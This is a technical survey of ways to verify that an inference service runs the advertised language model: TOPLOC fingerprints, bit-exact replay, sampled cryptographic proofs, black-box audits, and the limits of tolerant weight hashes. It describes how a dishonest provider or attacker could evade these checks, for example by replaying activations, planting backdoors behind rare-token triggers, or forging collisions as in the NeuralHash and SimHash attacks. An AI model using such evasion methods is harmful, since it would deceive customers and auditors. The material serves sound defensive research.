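One response is to keep only the numbers that rounding affects least. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) observed that the worst errors occur when two large numbers nearly cancel and leave a small remainder, so large activations are more stable. Across 2,000 prompts, they compared the exponents (the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size) from two honest computations. The exponents matched for 99.2% of the 64 largest activations in the last hidden layer, but for only 91.5% of all 4,096.

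TOPLOC therefore records the 128 largest activations in that layer, once for the prompt and once for every 32 new tokens. Storing each value with its position would take six bytes per activation, so TOPLOC instead finds a polynomial that passes through all the (position, value) points and stores only its coefficients.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose the two largest activations are at positions 10 and 23, and their bits, read as whole numbers, are 4 and 9. Modulo 11, the positions become 10 and 1. The polynomial

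P(x) = 1 + 8x mod 11

gives P(10) = 4 and P(1) = 9, so the prover stores only 11, 1 and 8. The verifier runs the model, finds its own largest activations, and evaluates P at their positions. If its second-largest activation is at position 24 instead, it computes P(2) = 6, which probably won't match the value it found there.

With 128 two-byte coefficients and two bytes for the modulus, a record takes 258 bytes. Storing all the activations for 32 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 262,000 bytes.

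The verifier accepts a record if it passes three tests, with these limits for models that compute in bfloat16:

- The exponents differ for at most 90 of the 128 activations.
- Among the others, the mantissas (the remaining digits, here a number from 0 to 127) differ by at most 10 on average.
- The median difference between those mantissas is at most 8.

Two random mantissas would differ by about 43 on average. In tests on different GPUs and attention software, honest runs had at most 28 exponent mismatches, an average mantissa difference of 6.3 and a median of 4. Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at such errors, so the lack of false alarms in the same tests is weaker evidence than it would be on new hardware.

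TOPLOC distinguished Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma-2-9B without error on 2,000 prompts. It also detected hidden instructions to advertise a vitamin supplement, avoid talking about homelessness or praise tacos. None of the four models is a fine-tuned copy of another, so these results provide little evidence that TOPLOC can detect light fine-tuning.

Ong and colleagues also report that the method distinguishes 32-bit from bfloat16 computation, but their table shows that it always detected bfloat16 presented as 32-bit and never detected the reverse. Customers are unlikely to mind the reverse, since they would receive more precision than advertised. A provider would be more tempted to save resources by using 8-bit floating-point numbers in place of bfloat16, and the margin for detecting that substitution was small. Ong and colleagues think a verifier might need the same device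 and attention software as the prover to detect it reliably.

Checking is up to 100 times as fast as generating the text, because the verifier already has all the words and can process them together instead of one at a time. A dishonest provider can exploit the same shortcut by writing the answer with a small model, running the advertised model once over the finished text, and submitting the activations from that run. TOPLOC accepts them because the advertised model did compute them. To catch this, a verifier would have to check that the advertised model would have picked those words, which requires the sampling settings and the random seed.

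### Reproducing the rounding errors

A verifier that could repeat the rounding exactly would not need tolerances. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether this is possible with ordinary serving software, using vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers without special settings for determinism. Repeated runs gave bit-identical results when they used the same batch size at each step and the same conditions that a load manifest would already record (the GPU type, the quantised weights, the software versions and the split across GPUs). The contents of the other requests in the batch never affected the result. Batch size changes while the server runs, so the server has to record it, which takes one integer per step. If the server mixes new prompts and half-finished answers in one batch, it also has to record which is which and how long each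 one is.

Some of the conditions are less strict than they appear. Two versions of the A100 gave identical results, as did two versions of the H100 and the newer H200, which has the same kind of matrix units. Changing from version 12.8 to 12.9 of NVIDIA's CUDA software made no difference on an A100, but changing from 11.8 to 12.1 shifted the internal activations by 1% to 5%.

Cankaya found only one source of true randomness, atomic additions, which let parallel threads add their results to a shared total as they finish. In these tests, atomic additions occurred only in certain kernels that unpack integer-quantised weights. Qwen3-8B quantised with GPTQ gave identical results with vLLM's Marlin kernel and varying results without it. Results from Kimi K2 Thinking also varied, because of how the software unpacked its 4-bit weights.

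A verifier without the same GPU can imitate it in software on an ordinary CPU. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces each of a GPU's rounding decisions and the order of additions in its matrix units. NVIDIA's chips approximate functions such as exponentials, so the program looks up the chips' results in tables, one of which takes 4 gigabytes. For the model Qwen3-4B, the program matched all 71 million recorded values from an attention block on an A100. It also reproduced a complete pass through the model's 36 layers for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens.

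The program is not yet complete. It exactly matched kernels from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source library, in every test, but PyTorch normally uses the closed-source library cuBLAS. On an H100 with a 100-token input, 37.9% of the program's values for one matrix multiplication differed from those of cuBLAS, which had used an undocumented kernel. Results also differed on an L40. The program does not support chips from other makers or mixture-of-experts models, although Cankaya expects both to be feasible.

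Exact comparison can reveal changes that rounding would hide. When Cankaya reran an A100's computations on an H100 without imitating the A100, a switch between two 4-bit quantisation methods was still obvious, because it produced a difference about 27 times the ordinary gap between the two chips' results. But a false claim about batch size was undetectable, which matters to a verifier who wants to know whether a server is secretly processing extra requests.

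The amount of computation is manageable if the verifier checks only a random sample, as in the MIRI design. Cankaya estimates that rerunning 3,200 typical requests a day on a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about three server CPUs, before multiplying by at least ten for imitating a GPU. A sample of that size would probably detect cheating if it affected 0.1% of requests. But an exact replay has to process the text word by word, as the original run did, because processing the finished text all at once rounds differently.

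A provider could also use kernels that give the same result at any batch size. With these kernels, the verifier doesn't need a record of the batch size, but also can't infer it from the results. Cankaya cites a version from Thinking Machines Lab that reduced throughput by about 20%, and DeepSeek's claim that its kernels for DeepSeek-V4 add very little overhead.

### Proofs of sampled steps

With a cryptographic proof, the verifier doesn't need the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* describes a system in which the provider first registers a commitment to its weights. For each request, the provider divides the computation into chunks and commits to the activations at every boundary between them. It always proves the first and last chunks, and it learns which others it must prove only after it has committed to the activations.

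In a test with Llama-2-70B, the provider proved five of the computation's 163 chunks. Creating the proof took 21 minutes and checking it took 46 seconds, but the preceding integer computation took 13.5 hours. Three of the five chunks were chosen at random from 161, so a single false chunk among those 161 had a 1.9% chance of being selected. The verifier would need 160 independent audits to catch the same cheating with 95% probability.

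The random choice has to come from outside the provider. If it depends only on the provider's own commitments, the provider can alter a boundary and try again until the sample misses the false chunks. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds in a test with GPT-2.

The proof also covers a slightly different model from the advertised one, because proof systems work with whole numbers and the provider has to convert the floating-point model to an integer version. For TinyLlama, a small language model, the two versions chose the same next token at about 85% of 334,705 positions. A valid proof identifies the registered integer model, so the customer needs separate evidence that this model behaves like the original. TrueOpen, the company that built the system, plans to use it in its own network and has a commercial interest in its success.

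One of TrueOpen's tests appears to contradict Cankaya. The researchers registered the same model ten times, and the 12 hexadecimal digits they printed of its weight fingerprint were the same each time. After each registration, they ran one input three times on a GPU and compared the second and third answers with the first. Only 16 of the 20 comparisons matched token for token, so an exact hash of the answers would have raised four false alarms even though the weights had not changed.

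The two findings are compatible. Cankaya's result covers vLLM and Transformers and makes an exception for kernels with atomic additions, while TrueOpen used its own integer software, which may contain such a kernel. But the test doesn't confirm Cankaya's explanation, because nobody has identified the kernel responsible. *Seal, Then Sample* attributes the mismatches to the order of floating-point operations. Integers add up to the same total in any order, so this could explain the mismatches only if some part of the software still uses floating-point arithmetic. Another possible cause is a programming error that lets threads read data too early. The findings would conflict if the answers still varied with every listed condition fixed and no atomic additions.

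### Auditing a service from outside

An ordinary customer gets none of this information. Most services return only text, or text with log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues examined which tests can detect a substitution under these conditions.

| Test | Different model | 8-bit copy | How a provider can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained to recognise a model's writing | About 98% accuracy in earlier work, 80% for two sizes of one model | 49% to 52%, no better than guessing | Use a quantised copy |
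| Asking the model what it is | Often reveals the family, not the size | No | Tell the substitute to give another name |
| Comparing many answers statistically | Not part of this experiment | Weak for small models, better for larger ones | Mix in genuine answers |
| Benchmark scores | Works if the substitute is clearly weaker | Scores usually too close | Recognise benchmark questions, or hide the temperature |
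| Exact match with a local copy | Honest services fail too | Honest services fail too | Not needed |
| Log probabilities | Strongest test | Strongest test | Withhold them |

The statistical test, which Gao and colleagues developed in 2024, measures how often answers from the service and a reference model have the same token in the same place. It then shuffles the two sets of answers to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. For the smaller models, it usually detected an 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It did better on larger models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit copy, detection fell to about the false-alarm rate.

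For the exact comparison, Cai and colleagues set the services to always choose the most likely token, which should remove all randomness. They sent 100 prompts to several services hosting Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and no service's outputs exactly matched those of their local copy. Given Cankaya's conditions, the likely reason is that the auditors didn't know the services' GPUs, software versions or batch sizes, so they could not repeat the same arithmetic. The comparison would be much more informative if providers disclosed these details with each answer.

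Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities also varied between GPUs and software versions, even in controlled tests. They consider log probabilities the best evidence available from software alone, but did not measure how often comparing them catches a substituted model. In March 2025, Anthropic, Mistral, AWS Bedrock and Nebius did not provide log probabilities.

Later methods improve on these tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* needs only one call to the service per prompt and works with natural questions, which makes an audit harder for the provider to recognise. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates how many questions an audit needs:

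m = ln(1/δ) / (εq).

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that one of its answers reveals it, and δ is the acceptable risk of missing it. If the provider diverts 10% of requests and each diverted answer has a 20% chance of revealing the substitute, about 150 questions are needed to keep the risk of missing it to 5%. When the researchers tested a 4-bit copy of a small Qwen3 model against the 16-bit original, q depended heavily on the question. The right questions exposed the copy, so quantisation can sometimes be detected from outside, even though text classifiers failed to detect 8-bit copies.

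### Rare triggers

Even a perfect test covers only the inputs it uses. Two models that match on 3,000 randomly chosen inputs could still differ on one in every thousand possible inputs.

An attacker can make the difference far rarer than that. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ sequences of three tokens. Suppose one of them triggers a backdoor, and an auditor tests a million random prompts of 1,000 tokens each. The chance that the trigger appears in any of them is about eight in a million. Testing on natural text works no better if the attacker picks a sequence that nobody would normally write.

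TrustSeed detected the backdoors in its experiments without being given the trigger, because fine-tuning and editing had also changed the activations on ordinary inputs. Comparing activations exactly is therefore much more sensitive than comparing answers.

A careful attacker can avoid leaving such traces. If a model uses its embeddings only for input, the attacker could alter the embedding of one rare token, and every activation would stay bit-identical on any input without that token. A TrustSeed challenge consists of one random token, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 it would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of using the altered embedding. A ReLU unit that outputs exactly zero unless the trigger appears also has no effect on any other input.

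Cankaya and Ong and colleagues propose checking a random sample of users' actual requests. This tests only whether the stated model produced the answers people received. An unused backdoor doesn't affect those answers, and a triggered answer will fail the check if it falls in the sample, but an attacker who uses the trigger only once or twice will probably escape detection. To establish that two models agree on every possible input, the verifier needs matching weights and code or an equivalence proof, and current proof tools cannot handle a large language model.

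## Why one hash cannot be both tolerant and secure

An ideal semantic hash would give a model and all its harmless variants the same digest, and every harmful variant a different one. An auditor could then publish a 32-byte digest, and a verifier could check a server by comparing its model's digest with the published one, even after the provider had quantised the model. A short proof shows that no such hash exists if "harmless" means "close to the original".

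### The chain argument

Suppose a hash h gives equal digests to any two weight settings less than a distance e apart. Take any two networks A and B of the same architecture, let D be the distance between them, and choose a whole number N larger than D/e. The networks

θ_i = A + (i/N)(B − A), for i = 0, 1, …, N,

lie on a straight line from A to B, and each is D/N from the next. Since D/N is less than e, neighbours share a digest, so

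h(A) = h(θ_1) = h(θ_2) = … = h(B).

With D = 100 and e = 0.3, the chain needs 334 steps. The argument holds for any networks A and B of that architecture, so all networks of that architecture have the same digest.

Computers store weights with limited precision, so they may be unable to store some networks on the line. The chain can instead change one weight at a time to the next storable value. In bfloat16, neighbouring values between −1 and 1 are at most 2^-8 (about 0.004) apart. With any tolerance above 0.004, such a chain therefore links every pair of networks whose weights lie in that range.

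Measuring distance by behaviour doesn't help, because a network's outputs change gradually as its weights move along the line. With short enough steps, each network behaves almost exactly like the next.

The argument holds even if most networks on the line are useless and a hash only has to handle working models. Fine-tuning also moves the weights in small steps, so someone who trains a backdoor into a good model produces a chain of working networks from the clean model to the harmful one. If each step is shorter than e, the clean and backdoored models share a digest.

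A designer therefore has to drop one of the assumptions. The hash can give some close pairs different digests, or the verifier can measure the distance between digests instead of requiring them to be equal.

### Rounding to a grid

Rounding every weight before hashing divides the space of weights into cells, and all networks in a cell share a digest. With a step of 0.1, the weights 0.151 and 0.249 both round to 0.2, but 0.149 rounds to 0.1. A harmless change from 0.149 to 0.151 therefore alters the digest, while a change from 0.151 to 0.249, which is 49 times as large, does not.

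Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, ran into this problem when they tried to repeat a training run on a different type of GPU. They computed in high precision and rounded the results to remove small differences between chips, but this failed because some values straddled a rounding boundary. In one of their examples, changing the order in which three numbers are added changes only the last bit of the 32-bit sum. One sum lies exactly halfway between the 16-bit values 23.375 and 23.390625 and rounds down, while the other is slightly larger and rounds up.

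The trainer can record which way it rounded borderline values so that the auditor can copy those choices. This method exactly reproduced the training of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on three types of GPU.

The publisher of a weight hash could do something similar by publishing how far each weight lies from the centre of its cell. A verifier would subtract these offsets before rounding, and each weight could then move by almost half a cell without changing the digest. However, the offsets take up a lot of data, and they only help when comparing a model with that publisher's.

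Differently shaped cells can't remove the edges. Vander Woude, Dixon and colleagues (2022), in *The Geometry of Rounding*, proved that if the cells have bounded size, there is always a point with at least d + 1 cells within any given distance of it, however small. Here d is the number of values being rounded. Vander Woude, Dixon and colleagues (2023) strengthened this in a second paper, *Geometry of Rounding*. If the cells have a volume of at most 1 and each value can move by up to ε, some point can reach at least

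(1 + 2ε)^d

different cells. For 1,000 values and ε = 0.01, that is about 400 million possible digests for what is nearly the same model.

This theorem describes the worst point, but on an ordinary grid with many dimensions, small changes move most points into a different cell too. If each of 1,000 values moves by 1% of a cell's width, the chance that none of them crosses an edge is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, and it is far smaller for a language model with billions of weights.

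Placing the cells at random gives a better guarantee for any particular pair of points. *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022) uses a scheme in which the chance that two points at distance ε fall in different cells is at most a constant times ε. But building these cells takes a number of steps exponential in d, so the scheme can't be used on all the weights of a language model. The publisher and verifier would also have to share the random choices, and an attacker who learned them could look for the edges of the cells.

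### Matching within a threshold

The other option is to compare digests by distance, as perceptual hashes do. The proof then doesn't apply, because close models no longer need equal digests. But "same model" is no longer transitive, so A can match B and B can match C without A matching C.

Suppose the codes have 100 bits and the threshold is 0.32. If B differs from A in 25 bits, and C differs from B in 25 other bits, each pair is 0.25 apart and matches. A and C are then 0.50 apart, which is as far apart as two random codes are on average.

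A registry therefore has to compare each upload with chosen reference models instead of sorting models into groups of identical ones. If it adds every matching upload to its references, the chain argument applies again, because someone can submit a series of slightly altered models and eventually get approval for one that is arbitrarily different from the original reference.

A cheater can also exploit a threshold. Srivastava and colleagues report that earlier researchers had forged "proofs of learning", which were meant to show that a company had carried out a training run. The verifier compared weights and had to tolerate differences between honest runs, and the forgeries took advantage of that tolerance.

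### Small changes that matter

Harmful changes often move the weights no further than harmless ones, so a threshold cannot reliably separate the two. Alsharkawy and colleagues edited a backdoor into GPT-2 XL by changing only 2% of its weights. Llama-2-7B-chat got a lineage score of 0.995 against its base model, although the extra training had turned a text predictor into a chat assistant. Quantisation is usually harmless but shifts nearly every weight.

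A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how large the mismatch can be. Suppose a provider quantises 8 billion weights with a step of 0.005. The rounding errors are spread evenly between −0.0025 and 0.0025, so their typical size is 0.005/√12, or 0.00144. The distance between the original and the copy is then

0.00144 × √(8 × 10⁹) ≈ 129.

An attacker instead rewrites the embedding of one rare token to act as a trigger, changing each of its 4,096 numbers by 0.1. This moves the model by

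0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4.

The harmless copy is 20 times as far from the original as the backdoored copy, so any threshold that accepts the harmless copy also accepts the backdoored one. A different distance measure would help only if it could distinguish the small changes that matter from those that don't. Comparing outputs would reveal the backdoor only if the test inputs included the trigger, which is very unlikely.

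### Deliberate collisions

An attacker can also start with a model that is far from the approved one and adjust it until its code matches. The best-documented attacks of this kind are on image hashes. In 2021, Apple announced NeuralHash, a perceptual hash for detecting known images of child sexual abuse before users uploaded them to iCloud. A neural network turns each picture into 128 numbers, a fixed matrix converts these into 96 numbers, and the signs of those 96 give a 96-bit code.

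Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the network and the matrix from a Mac. They hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs to stand in for Apple's database, then tried to give each of 10,000 unrelated pictures the dog code closest to its own. They used gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel affects the 96 numbers, to adjust each picture step by step until all the signs matched.

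This worked for 90.81% of the pictures and took about 1,190 steps on average. Some of the altered pictures had visible patches of colour, but the average similarity to the original was 0.96 on a scale where 1 means identical. Matching one particular code would probably be harder than matching whichever of 20,580 codes was closest. Apple later abandoned the detection system, at least for the time being. In *Nearly Optimal Property Preserving Hashing*, Holmgren, Liu and colleagues give privacy violations caused by such collisions as one reason.

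Replacing the neural network with a fixed formula does not prevent this. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) notes that attackers have also forged matches for Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ, approximating the gradients they could not calculate.

For SimHash, with its one bit per random direction, simple algebra is enough. Suppose a verifier applies it directly to 8 billion weights with 1,024 public directions r_1, …, r_1024. The attacker wants to run a harmful model X but present the code of the approved model A. He computes the difference A − X, takes the part of it that lies in the space spanned by the 1,024 directions, and adds that part, c, to X. Then

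r_j · (X + c) = r_j · A

for every j, so all 1,024 bits match. The typical length of c relative to the whole difference is

√(1,024 / (8 × 10⁹)) ≈ 0.0004.

The attacker therefore has to change X by only about 0.04% of its distance from A, even if the two models are unrelated. A low-precision format would round away such tiny changes, so he might have to alter fewer weights by larger amounts. The attack doesn't directly apply to hashes that use other features, such as kurtosis, but there is no proof that those hashes would resist a different attack.

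### What one collision-resistance result covers

*Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) treats a network as a hash function whose input is its weights and whose output is the list of labels it assigns to a fixed set of data. A collision is two different weight settings that give the same labels.

The network has a single layer of N weights, each either −1 or 1. It multiplies the weights by a random matrix of P data points, then applies a square wave, which alternates between −1 and 1 as its input grows, to produce one label per data point. The number of labels per weight is α = P/N, and the function compresses the weights only if α is below 1.

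Above a certain α, collisions still exist but have an "overlap gap", meaning that among several collisions, some pair must be either very similar or very different. This gap rules out "stable" algorithms, whose answers change only slightly when the data changes slightly. Benedetti and colleagues conjecture that all other efficient algorithms fail too. In one test, a message-passing algorithm stopped finding collisions at α ≈ 0.15, well below the predicted gap threshold of about 0.9. Benedetti and colleagues assume a symmetry in part of the calculation. They confirmed it analytically only in special cases, though numerical checks agreed with it.

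The result has little bearing on language models, which have many layers, finely graded weights and smoother activation functions. Collisions are easy to find in a language model, for example by reordering its hidden units or by changing the embedding of a token that the data set doesn't contain. Benedetti and colleagues leave more complex networks to future work.

Their design is also the opposite of a tolerant hash. The network is vulnerable to collisions between very similar weight settings, so they first pass the input through an error-correcting code, which turns even slightly different inputs into very different weights.

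### Property-preserving hashes

Cryptographers have found a way to combine some tolerance with security. Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions*, define a hash h with a separate procedure, Eval, that compares two digests. For a property P such as "x and y differ in at most t places", the requirement is

Eval(h(x), h(y)) = P(x, y).

In the strongest version, called "robust", even an attacker who knows everything about h can't feasibly find two inputs for which this equation fails. The chain argument doesn't apply because close inputs may have different digests.

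One of their constructions hashes many overlapping subsets of the data with an ordinary cryptographic hash. A toy version has six weights in a ring and hashes each pair of neighbours, (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on up to (6, 1). Changing one weight changes two of the six digests. Changing two or more weights changes at least three, so the number of changed digests shows whether more than one weight differs. To hide a change, an attacker would have to find a collision in the cryptographic hash. The real construction uses much larger subsets, so that the digests take up less space than the data. It also lets Eval give either answer for intermediate distances, called the "don't care" zone.

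Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin (2021), in *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions*, removed the need for this zone with a hash whose security rests on standard lattice problems. But the digest has to be long. Holmgren and colleagues prove that a hash of n bits that tolerates t differences needs more than

log2 (n choose t)

bits, where (n choose t) is the number of ways to choose t positions out of n. The reason is that someone who has the digest of x and a copy that differs from x in exactly t places can recover x. He flips one bit of the copy at a time and runs Eval. If the bit was wrong, flipping it brings the copy closer and Eval still reports a match. If it was right, the copy is now too far away. The digest therefore has to contain enough information to locate all t differences.

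An 8-billion-parameter model in bfloat16 has 128 billion bits. Tolerating changes to 1% of them requires a digest of about 1.3 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the weights. Tolerating changes to 11% requires a digest half the size of the model. The recovery procedure also puts secret models at risk, because a thief with a slightly outdated copy could use the digest to reconstruct the current weights.

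Counting changed bits is a poor way to measure quantisation, which changes many values slightly. Two recent papers use other distances:

- Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, add up the sizes of the changes, separately for increases and decreases. Their scheme is robust in only one direction. An attacker can't make two close images look far apart, but they don't prove that he can't make two distant ones look close, which is the error a dishonest provider would want. Comparing 28 × 28 greyscale images took 0.08 seconds with changes of up to 1%, and the time grows with the square of the tolerated distance.
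- Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, use ordinary Euclidean distance. They multiply the data by a random matrix and round the result. The digest preserves distances only up to a factor, which for small whole-number data is roughly the factor by which the hash reduces the number of values. Shrinking a model's weights to a tenth as many numbers could thus distort distances about tenfold.

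Even a perfect hash of this kind would only measure distance, and in the earlier calculation the backdoored model is closer to the original than the quantised model is. Bogdanov and colleagues discuss the missing piece, a map that turns differences in meaning into Euclidean distances and makes collisions infeasible to find. Such a map could be combined with their hash, but they leave open how to build one.

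### False matches in a large registry

Tolerant hashes also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, and these add up in a large collection. Suppose a registry holds 1,000,000 models, of which 100 derive from a particular company's model. The company searches it with a hash that detects 99% of derivatives and wrongly matches 0.1% of other models. It finds 99 of the 100 derivatives, along with

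999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

unrelated models. Only 9% of the matches are correct.

| False-positive rate | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.0001% | 99 | 1 | 99% |

LoRA-Hash achieved similar error rates on image adapters. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is much lower, such as below one in a million, a tester would need about three million independent comparisons with no false matches. The lineage score has been tested on only seven unrelated public models.

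### Ways to work within the limits

Keeping part of the hash secret makes deliberate collisions harder, because the attacker can't calculate which changes will help. Holmgren and colleagues note that encrypting the digests of a non-robust hash under a secret key protects it against an attacker who can submit inputs and see the results but can't read the code. Every verifier then needs the key or has to trust someone who holds it, so the public can no longer check a digest independently. The hash may not stay secret, either. Bogdanov and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker with very limited access to a secret linear hash can reconstruct it. A secret key also doesn't stop a backdoored model from matching if it is close to the original.

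Errors in tolerant hashes do less harm when the hashes are used only to find candidates. In the registry example, the company could run a slower comparison of the full weights on the 1,099 matches. If this second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would leave 98 true matches and about one false one. But two tests of the same weights will probably share some mistakes. This approach suits model owners looking for unlicensed copies, because they can investigate each match before accusing anyone.

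Exact hashes joined by attested conversions are a better fit for a provider that has to prove it is running an audited model. Each conversion has a signed record, and these records link one model to another. Because each record specifies the operation, a verifier can accept quantisation with approved settings and reject fine-tuning, no matter how little it changed the weights. The method needs the provider's cooperation, so it can't identify a stolen model whose new owner keeps no records.
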